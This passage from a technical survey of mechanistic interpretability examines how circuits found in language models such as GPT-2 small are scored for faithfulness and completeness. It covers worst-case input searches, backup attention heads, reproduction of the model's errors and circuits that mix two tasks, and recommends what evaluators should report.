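Wu and colleagues explain this by comparing the circuit and the model to two curves over the space of possible inputs. A poor circuit's curve may cross the model's curve at the prompt being tested, which gives a near-perfect score. Adding edges can bring the curves closer overall but move them apart at that prompt. A large set of prompts samples many points along the curves, so scores for whole datasets improve more steadily as the circuit grows.

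To reduce this noise, they define the pessimistic unfaithfulness of a circuit as the highest unfaithfulness found at that size or any larger size. Suppose the scores for one prompt are as follows:

| Edges | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic unfaithfulness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The 50-edge circuit's crossing, which was probably luck, no longer improves its score, and the pessimistic score can never get worse as edges are added. Wu and colleagues also ran their checks with the ordinary score and found generally the same trends, with more noise.

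The pessimistic score depends on a series of circuits. The 50-edge circuit scores 5.0 because of an error that a different circuit makes. The score also depends on which sizes the researchers test, since testing more sizes can raise the maximum but never lower it. The score is useful for judging a method that ranks edges and can produce a circuit of any size. It can't be applied to a single hand-built circuit, such as the one for IOI, which has no larger versions to compare with.

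The erratic scores also matter for searches that stop when a circuit reaches a target score, as in Bertolazzi and colleagues' work. If faithfulness can pass through 100% and keep changing as the circuit grows, the first circuit to reach the target may have done so by luck. Testing several larger circuits would show whether the score stays there.

### Misses that small denominators don't explain

Wu and colleagues' argument about the extreme ratios is convincing. A score of 20,000% on one prompt is hardly evidence of a catastrophic failure, and a mean ratio that includes it is close to meaningless.

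Outliers can't account for the wide interquartile range that Miller and colleagues found, because a few extreme values barely affect quartiles. If the range is 50 points wide, then wherever it is centred, at least a quarter of the prompts miss 100% by 25 points or more. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, only about 4% of IOI prompts have a logit difference below 1, too few to move a quartile far. Some of the moderate variation must still come from the denominator, since a gap of 0.5 is 25% of an effect of 2 but only 10% of an effect of 5. We can't tell how much from Wu and colleagues' experiments, because they scored circuits found by their own search method, not the 26-head circuit.

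Their IOI results leave the same question open. Even when each prompt had its own circuit of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small, the average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2. A few prompts with small effects could explain that average, or the circuits could be moderately wrong on many prompts. The median would help distinguish these two cases.

Miller and colleagues also found large differences between prompts for a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. They scored this circuit by the probability of the right answer, which involves no division, so small denominators can't be the cause. But the full model's probability also varies between prompts, so the circuit may be correctly reproducing some of the model's variation.

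Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for scoring a whole dataset, for two reasons. First, search methods usually average edge scores over all prompts, so the resulting circuit is designed to reproduce the summed effect. Second, the ratio of means gives little weight to prompts with small effects. The second reason is good, but the first is about how researchers find circuits, which has no bearing on whether a circuit explains what the model does on a given prompt.

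Neither reason addresses cancellation. In the four-prompt example, the unfaithfulness computed from the ratio of means is 8%, while averaging the unfaithfulness of each prompt gives 275%. The second method takes absolute values before averaging, so the errors on prompts 2 and 3 add up instead of cancelling. Prompt 4 inflates the 275%, but the 8% hides two errors of 50%. Wu and colleagues' finding makes this more worrying. If the largest gaps tend to occur where the model's effect is large, they fall on the prompts with the most weight in the ratio of means, where cancellation can hide the most.

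Small effects aren't always harmless either. If we consider only the two names in an IOI prompt, a logit difference of 0.1 gives the right one a probability of 52%, and a difference of 1.1 gives it 75%. The circuit is therefore off by 23 percentage points on prompt 4. On prompt 2, where the gap in logits is twice as large, the probability changes only from 98.2% to 99.8%. An evaluator who wants to understand the model's mistakes should care about prompts like prompt 4, because a small gap there can change which name is more likely.

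### What to report for each circuit

The common summaries differ in which of the two problems they are exposed to. The table applies them to the four prompts.

| Summary | Value | Can misses cancel? | Can one tiny effect dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 108% | Yes | No |
| Mean of ratios | 350% | Yes | Yes |
| Median ratio | 125% | Yes | No |
| Mean of \|1 − ratio\| | 275% | No | Yes |
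| Mean absolute gap | 1.25 | No | No |
| Mean absolute gap / mean absolute effect | 41% | No | No |

The last row has the advantages of both approaches. It resembles the ratio of means, gives little weight to prompts with tiny effects, and counts every miss. Like the ratio of means, it fails when the model has hardly any effect on the dataset as a whole.

A useful report contains the following:

1. The ratio of means, for comparison with published results, with a statement that it is one.
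2. The median of the per-prompt ratios and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles.
3. The mean absolute gap in its original units and as a share of the model's mean absolute effect.
4. The share of prompts on which the circuit and the model prefer different answers.
5. A plot of each prompt's gap against the size of the model's effect.

The ratios should keep their signs. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative ratios as they are instead of setting them to zero, because the sign carries information. A negative ratio usually means that the circuit did worse than the baseline. But when the model's own effect is negative, a circuit that prefers the right answer also gets a negative ratio, because it disagrees with the model. In such cases, the gap is easier to interpret than the ratio.

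The plot is most useful for showing why the ratios vary. With the signed gap on the vertical axis, a circuit that recovers 60% of the effect on every prompt produces a straight line sloping down from zero. If the points stay in a level band near zero, the circuit's errors are about the same size everywhere, and any extreme ratios come from the small effects at the left edge. If points on the right lie both far above and far below zero, the circuit makes large errors in opposite directions, which cancel out in the ratio of means.

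For circuits, coverage needs both a lower and an upper limit on the ratio. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) treats a circuit as sufficient for a task once its mean of ratios exceeds 80%. It notes that its normalisation typically keeps faithfulness between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Under the same rule, three of the four prompts in the example would pass individually, including the one at 1,100%. If the ratio must be between 80% and 120%, only prompt 1 passes.

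Miller and colleagues' advice to report the worst case is sound, but it should be applied to the gap rather than the ratio. The prompt with the worst ratio is often just the one with the smallest denominator. The largest gap identifies a prompt on which the circuit and the model actually behave differently, and the evaluator can read that prompt and look for the reason. The largest gap tends to grow with the number of prompts tested, so the report should state that number or also give the 95th percentile of the absolute gap.

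## Searching for the worst inputs and the worst removals

A set of test prompts can only reveal the failures its prompts trigger. Finding out how badly a circuit can fail requires searching over both inputs and sets of components to remove. The search needs to include removals because a circuit that matches the intact model may stop matching when the same components are removed from both.

### Worst inputs for three circuits

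In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for inputs on which three published circuits behave least like the full model. One was the IOI circuit. The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, and the docstring circuit names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. They measured the difference between model and circuit with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

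KL = sum over tokens of p_model × ln(p_model / p_circuit)

The divergence is 0 when the model's and the circuit's predictions agree exactly. If the model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.6 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%, while 2.5 means 8% and 8.8 means 0.015%. The formula doesn't divide by the model's effect, so it avoids the tiny denominators that distort faithfulness ratios.

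For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary ("clean") prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt and used the corrupted one for resample ablation. This pairing is less restricted than in the original datasets, where the two IOI prompts in a pair share the same object and place, so they also ran the test on a million pairs matched in the original way.

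| KL divergence | IOI, free | IOI, matched | Greater-than, free | Greater-than, matched | Docstring, free | Docstring, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 | 2.09 | 0.08 | 3.91 | 1.38 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 1.65 | 3.77 | 0.20 | 6.66 | 3.29 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 0.33 | 8.03 | 4.57 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 3.85 | 4.63 | 0.46 | 9.46 | 6.06 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 | 5.31 | 0.60 | 12.07 | 9.97 |

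The matched IOI results are the clearest example of a tolerable-looking mean hiding much worse cases. The mean is 0.59, and the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above it. The paper lists ten of the worst pairs, and in all ten the model preferred the right name while the circuit preferred the giver's name.

With free pairing, even the mean is bad. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this pairing because Wang and colleagues' explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the object or the place, the model doesn't need the extra information that the ablation removes, and all the prompts still follow the template. The pairing is therefore a fair test of the explanation as stated, but it probably also tests the choice between a name and a pronoun, which Wang and colleagues had left out of the task. One corrupted prompt reads "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a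 drink to", where "them" would be a natural next word. In eight of the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top choice was "them", apparently because the parts outside the circuit were carrying the corrupted prompt's own answer into the output. This failure is therefore weak evidence about how the model chooses between two names.

The sizes of the free-pairing figures also need some caution. In the other two of those ten pairs, the circuit's top choice was the right name. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the top choice always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257 and can add at most 10.8 to the divergence. The paper gives these two pairs divergences of 13.50 and 13.35, which is hard to explain if the figure covers only the next word. The matched results don't have this problem, so they are a better guide to the size of the errors.

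### What the worst cases have in common

Six of the ten worst freely paired IOI prompts mention a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that some components outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. The list alone is weak evidence for this, because the other four pairs, including the worst, involve a basketball, and the four kisses all come from one prompt about Erica and Justin. Grouping all million pairs by object gives better support. The circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces at the highest percentiles, although it also did badly on some other combinations of object and place. The dataset has only eight objects, so objects outside it may be worse.

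For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs share a single corrupted prompt. In each of them, the circuit output "file", a parameter in the corrupted prompt but not in the clean one. An evaluator can separate the two kinds of failure by arranging the results in a grid, with a row for each clean prompt and a column for each corrupted one. A high row average suggests that the circuit handles that clean prompt badly, while a high column average suggests an unlucky choice of replacement activations, which matters less to someone who wants to know how the model treats real text.

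The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst freely paired cases, its top choice was the same as the model's. The worst cases have a simple explanation. A clean prompt with the year 1694 allows only five two-digit answers, while a corrupted prompt ending in 01 allows almost all of them, so any leakage from the corrupted prompt spreads the circuit's probability over many wrong years. In the worst matched case, starting from 1520, the model's top answers were 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but the circuit seems to lack the model's preference for round numbers.

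A high divergence isn't always a serious error. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), which studies chains of reasoning written by language models, found that KL-based scores became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. A search for the largest KL may therefore favour prompts on which the model is very confident. Checking whether the circuit's top answer differs from the model's helps identify the serious errors. Any pattern among the worst cases needs testing on new prompts, because a search through a million pairs will produce some patterns by chance.

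Random sampling only tests prompts that the template can generate, but knowledge of the circuit can help researchers design harder ones. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that detects the repeated name should make more mistakes when both names repeat. When Mary was the right answer, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the other name. They didn't work out what the circuit does on these prompts, so that would be a natural next test.

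### How many prompts a tail estimate needs

If a failure affects 0.5% of prompts, a random test of 100 prompts has a 61% chance (0.995^100) of missing it. An evaluator needs about 600 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it. In general, the number needed for that chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), where f is the share of prompts affected, or about 3/f when f is small.

| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 100 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
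|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Estimating a percentile takes more data than spotting a single failure. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to get an upper bound on a high percentile by reading off a slightly higher one from the sample. Suppose the evaluator wants to bound the true p-th percentile and uses a margin ε. With n independent samples, the value to report is the one ranked ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ from the bottom. The probability that it really is an upper bound is

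P(X ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1),

where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01, 1,282 samples give 95% confidence. The evaluator sorts the 1,282 divergences and reports the 52nd largest. A margin of 0.04 needs only 59 samples, but the bound is then simply the largest of the 59, which may be far above the true 95th percentile. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, the requirement is 1,049.

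These numbers assume independent samples, but a million pairs built from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts aren't independent. The paper cautiously suggests counting them as 1,000 samples. That gives about 92% confidence in a bound on the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. The 99.9th percentile is much less certain, since 1,000 independent samples have a 37% chance of containing nothing above it. The matched pairs are independent, so the percentiles in those columns are more reliable.

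Like the largest gap between circuit and model, the largest divergence grows with the size of the test. The largest of n samples is typically close to the value that only 1/n of all samples exceed. For the matched IOI pairs, the maximum would therefore be around 2.5 in a test of 100 pairs, 3.9 in a test of 1,000 and 5.3 in a test of 10,000, while the maximum over the million pairs was 8.83. The same circuit could look more than three times as bad in a larger test. Comparisons between circuits should use a percentile, or maxima from equally large tests.

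Whether one terrible input matters depends on the claim. It hardly affects a description of what the model usually does, and the 95th or 99th percentile is more informative there. But one ordinary prompt on which the circuit outputs the wrong name refutes a claim that the circuit always behaves like the model.

### Proving a bound instead of sampling

Sampling can't rule out failures on untested inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces sampling with proof for small image classifiers. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same image, then uses a neural network verifier to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image within a small distance of the original. The algorithm starts from the whole model and removes a component only if this guarantee still holds without it.

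They compared these circuits with ones found by the same procedure using sampled inputs instead of proofs. Across four image datasets, the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits did so in 100% of cases, by construction, and were only slightly larger. The method can also prove agreement over a range of replacement activations. Circuits found with the usual zero or mean ablation passed that test in 33% to 63% of cases.

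The cost is time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. The authors acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes around chosen images, and swapping "drink" for "kiss" in a prompt is not a small numerical change. (The similarly named *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee: that the search will return the same circuit after limited changes to the dataset.)

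### Removing the same components from the circuit and the model

Completeness is about what happens when parts are missing. Wang and colleagues define it by removing the same components from the circuit and the model, then comparing what remains. Let C be the circuit, M the full model, K any subset of the circuit's components and F the mean logit difference over the test prompts. Then

incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

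and the circuit is complete if this is small for every possible K. When K is empty, the formula simply measures faithfulness. In their example of a model with two identical circuits, suppose that the logit difference is 4.0 and that K is the whole of the one circuit the researcher found. The circuit then drops to 0 while the model stays at 4.0, so the incompleteness is 4.0.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues chose them in three ways:

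- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed each class of heads, such as all the heads that copy the right name to the output.
- They ran a greedy search, which starts with nothing removed, draws a few random heads at each step and adds the one that raises the incompleteness most. (The printed pseudocode instead picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score most, so anyone reusing it should check which version they want.)

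The random subsets and the head classes all gave low incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these subsets combined two name-copying heads with three heads from earlier steps of the mechanism. The researchers couldn't explain what these mixed sets had in common.

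The random test was unlikely to find such sets. The four greedy sets the paper lists contain four to seven heads, whereas a uniformly random subset of 26 heads contains 13 on average, and only about 1.4% contain seven or fewer. Removing half of a circuit may also damage both the circuit and the model so badly that their scores agree only because neither can do the task. Evaluators who sample removals at random should therefore draw subsets of a fixed size and repeat the test for several sizes.

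The greedy search can fail to show which of two circuits is more complete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which was about as faithful as the full circuit. Removing random subsets or classes of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. The greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both, which showed only that neither was complete. F is also an average over prompts, so even the greedy search can miss a removal that raises the values for some prompts and lowers them for others.

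The definition of completeness also has a loophole. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that removing components from an incomplete circuit can sometimes make it complete. K, the set of components removed in a test, can contain only components of the circuit, so a smaller circuit undergoes fewer tests. A fair comparison of two circuits requires the same list of removals for both, including components that only one of them contains.

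### Backup heads

The best-known cause of incompleteness is the group of heads that take over when researchers ablate the three main name-copying heads of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues identified eight, which they called backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the main heads, while the others follow different patterns, such as copying both names equally. Heads that normally work against the right name also compensate by opposing it less, and one started to favour it. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this compensation, but they didn't test this.

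Standard search methods tend to miss such heads. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to explain why in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the effect. Most searches start with the model running normally and corrupt one component at a time. Corrupting one side of an OR gate changes nothing, so a search that prunes as it goes discards that side and keeps the other, which has become essential. A method that scores each component separately in the intact model can discard both. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one component at a time finds both sides, because restoring either is enough to produce the effect. But this approach has trouble with AND gates, where restoring one component alone does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore combine both directions.

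Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model. To find backups, they ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows.

On the IOI task, removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight known backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the first method's figure to about 40%, so it was detecting a response to the loss of these particular heads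 rather than to damage in general.

Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, below the documented circuit's 0.30. These scores are for one removal, that of the three main heads, so they can't be compared with the greedy maximum of 3.09. The researcher also has to supply the primary set for the method. In eight other models, the selected heads improved a circuit more than random heads did, but they beat the model's next most relevant heads, a stronger control, in only five.

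### Which removals to test

Many researchers skip the search over subsets and ablate the whole circuit at once, as Arora and colleagues do for their completeness score. Chen and colleagues adopt this test because a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. Shi and colleagues ran a strict version, testing whether the scores of what remains are still statistically related to the full model's scores across prompts. Of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, only the one for repeating an earlier sequence passed. Removing any of the other three (IOI, greater-than and docstring) left some of the relevant information behind.

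However, the damage from removing a circuit doesn't by itself prove that the circuit is complete. Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts and found that removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. The leftover parts can push the output in the wrong direction, which makes a circuit look more necessary than it is.

Two further checks take little extra work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the circuit, repeats the search on what is left and measures the faithfulness of the best circuit it finds. That faithfulness was close to zero in all four models. According to the paper, this rules out a compact backup that the method can detect, but not one spread over many components. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) ablates one component at a time in both the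 circuit and the full model. If an ablation damages the circuit's performance more than the full model's, something outside the circuit was probably compensating. The paper also runs the check on a toy model with built-in redundancy, which shows whether the check can detect a backup. Every completeness test would benefit from such a control.

Completeness may also require a much larger circuit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the circuit became complete within the layers under study only once it contained 189 heads, and at that size it did the task better than the intact model. The paper acknowledges that this circuit is not sparse. Researchers who want a short explanation may have to accept an incomplete one, and should list the removals under which it fails.

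## Splitting prompts by the model's errors, wording and mechanism

A circuit can fail on a whole category of prompts even if its average is good and no single prompt looks alarming. Scoring each category separately can reveal this. The evaluator should choose the categories before seeing the circuit's scores, because a search through enough of them will always turn up a bad one. Each split also needs a control, to show that the difference comes from the property in question:

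| Split prompts by | To find out | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model answered correctly | Whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes | Correct answers that were equally close calls |
| Wording | Whether the circuit depends on the template | Circuits found on two halves of one template's prompts |
| Variant of the task | Whether one circuit combines several mechanisms | The noise in each variant's score |
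| Similarity of the model's computation | Whether there are groups that nobody has labelled | Random groups of the same sizes |

### Prompts the model gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, gave the model and the circuit the same fixed list of candidate answers for each prompt and recorded which answer each ranked highest. They then computed two scores:

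correct agreement = share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

If the circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, that counts as a disagreement, because the circuit is supposed to explain the model, not do the task well.

On the IOI task, the candidates are the two names in the prompt. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the published 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three were set up to match the model's full output, whether right or wrong. The table gives the results for these circuits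 under mean ablation, along with those for two circuits for the docstring task.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap (points) | Gap among equally close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 | 81.9 |
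| Docstring, published | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | −3.8 | −12.6 |

The published IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. Faithfulness can't show this because the errors are so rare. If a circuit raised the logit difference by 1.0 on every error and matched the model exactly on all other prompts, the mean logit difference would rise by less than 0.01, or about 0.25% of GPT-2 small's mean of 3.56.

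Overall agreement has the same weakness. In a separate test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 small made 225 errors. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on the other 25,775 prompts, or 99.1%, without reproducing a single error. The published circuit matched 99.34% of the model's correct answers and 14.22% of its errors, so it agreed with the model on 25,637 prompts, or 98.6%.

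A circuit can fail to reproduce a model's errors even when those errors are common. Zhang and colleagues used multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge to find a circuit in Google's Gemma-2 2B, and the model got 38% of those prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign either. When Zhang and colleagues switched the published docstring circuit from mean to resample ablation, the gap shrank from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A report should therefore give both agreement scores, not just the gap.

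With more than two candidate answers, a circuit can also give a different wrong answer from the model's. Suppose the model makes 100 errors, and the circuit gives the same wrong answer on 40 of them, a different wrong answer on 25 and the right answer on 35. Error agreement is 40%, but the circuit is wrong on 65% of the model's errors. Reporting both figures shows whether, when the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's error, it tends to give the right answer or a different wrong one.

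Evaluators can't do any of this if they discard the model's wrong answers before testing, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did in their study of arithmetic errors.

### Whether the errors are only close calls

The model may make most of its errors on prompts where two answers are nearly tied. Any small difference between circuit and model could then flip the answer, and low error agreement would show only that near-ties are hard to copy. If so, equally close correct answers should flip just as often. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing errors with correct answers whose margins (the difference between the model's top two logits) were within 0.1 of theirs. The last column of the table gives the gap among these pairs.

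On IOI, 805 of the 884 errors had a partner, and matching hardly changed the published circuit's gap. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the close errors, so it wasn't changing close answers at random. Closeness mattered more for the EAP-IG circuit, where matching removed nearly a third of the gap under mean ablation and about half under resample ablation. The gap remained positive for all four IOI circuits under each of three types of ablation.

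The results for other tasks were mixed:

- On the docstring task, matching reduced the published circuit's gap by only four points. The EAP-IG circuit, which already reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers, did so by a wider margin after matching.
- On ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones. That is lower than its error agreement of 54.9%, so closeness could account for the whole gap.
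- On ARC-Easy with Gemma-2 2B, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained for circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the connections.
- On subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors had a partner, too few to settle the matter.

The objection therefore holds for some of the science-question circuits but not for the IOI ones. However, the matching does not rule out a second innocent explanation, which is that the circuit favours the right name by a constant amount. Such a circuit would reproduce the model's correct answers but not its narrow errors, even if it contained everything that determines which prompts the model gets wrong.

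### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would make the published IOI circuit reproduce the errors. Each of the circuit's 26 heads is active at one position in the prompt. The search considered 3,574 additions, each a single head at one further position, and selected 63. It rewarded error agreement and penalised circuit size and any loss of correct agreement beyond half a percentage point.

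On the 26,000 test prompts, which the search had not used, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%. An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement would have seen almost no difference between the two circuits.

The extended circuit has more than three times as many parts, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. Random additions with the same structure reached an error agreement of 17% to 41%, with a median of 29%, which would account for about a quarter of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested the constant-bias explanation by shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name until its correct agreement matched the extended circuit's. This gave an error agreement of only 20.4%.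 The restored heads must therefore carry information about which particular prompts the model gets wrong. Restoring them may reduce correct agreement a little more than the main test suggests, since the drop was 0.85 points on a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts.

Part of the missing information is about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with the corresponding activations for "snack", the circuit went back to predicting the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Much of this effect passes through heads already in the circuit, which suppress the repeated name. When the researchers held those heads' output fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the circuit did especially badly on certain objects.

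Simpler remedies lost more agreement on correct answers. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a test set with 225 errors among 26,000 prompts, the circuit would match the model on about 62 more errors and nearly 2,000 fewer correct answers.

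A circuit may reproduce a model's error for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

### One circuit for two tasks

Splitting the test set can't reveal every problem. If the prompts used to find a circuit involve two mechanisms, the circuit may contain both and score well on every part of the test set. Rai and colleagues deliberately created this situation by mixing tasks, including two-number addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a prompt such as "The coin is in box A, the lamp is in box F. Box A contains the" and should answer "coin". The researchers searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition prompts, entity-binding prompts or half of each, and kept 5% of the connections each time.

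| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are useless for each other's task, but the mixed circuit is at least as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. It is mostly a combination of the two. About 15% of its connections appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks the same way.

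This pattern doesn't appear with every mixture. With EAP, a simpler gradient method, it appeared in seven of nine combinations of model and task pair. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so separate scores would have revealed the problem. When the mixed circuit does well on both parts, the evaluator has to split the prompts before the search, find a circuit on each part and test it on the other.

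Rai and colleagues applied this cross-test to pairs of variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty (two names or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the vocabulary ("Person X" instead of a name). A circuit transfers to another variant if it scores about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for the noise in a 200-prompt test. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven.

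The largest drops came from entity binding with eight boxes. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The circuit found on eighth-item questions scored 0.93 on those questions and 1.22 on first-item questions, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer.

This test penalises only scores that are too low. In the same model, the circuit found on lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-item circuit scored 1.11. The eight-item circuit counts as transferring, even though it produced nearly twice the full model's effect. The two-item circuit fell well short on lists of eight, so this pair would fail in both directions if the test also penalised scores that are too high. Seven is therefore probably an undercount of the mismatched circuits.

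Some of the seven are borderline, however. In one pair, the smaller shortfall was 5.9 percentage points, against a noise threshold of 5.3. The threshold also treats each circuit as fixed, although a search on new prompts from the same variant would return a somewhat different circuit. The strongest evidence comes from replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y", which broke transfer in both directions in all three models. By contrast, every pair of sequence-completion variants transferred both ways. Changing the wording or difficulty can therefore bring in a different mechanism, but it often doesn't.

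### How much of the circuit changes with the wording

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and measured how many connections the circuits shared. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups. Templates also affected the circuits on the IOI and year-comparison tasks and in Pythia-160M.

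Other studies report much more sharing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a type of attention head it calls "lexical task heads" and reports that an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same under two styles of prompting. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. Components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when they built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers that process each position separately), but only 3.9% when they built them from single neurons.

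The level of detail probably explains much of the disagreement, since two prompts can use the same heads but different connections between them. Shared heads and blocks are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a component that appears in every circuit reveals little about how the model does any one task. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points under one of their two methods.

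In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) show that a circuit can change between prompts while its heads stay the same. Their method finds the small part of each attention head's input that directs its attention to a particular word. They traced one circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly, using 15 wordings and both name orders, and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order and showed no clear pattern by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that followed the wording.

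For example, one of GPT-2 small's main name-copying heads uses different cues depending on whether the right name comes first or second. When it comes second, as in "Then, Peter and Anna went to the park. Peter gave a ball to", four earlier heads mark "Anna" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. When the right name comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A list of heads would be the same in both cases. These descriptions come from a language model, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

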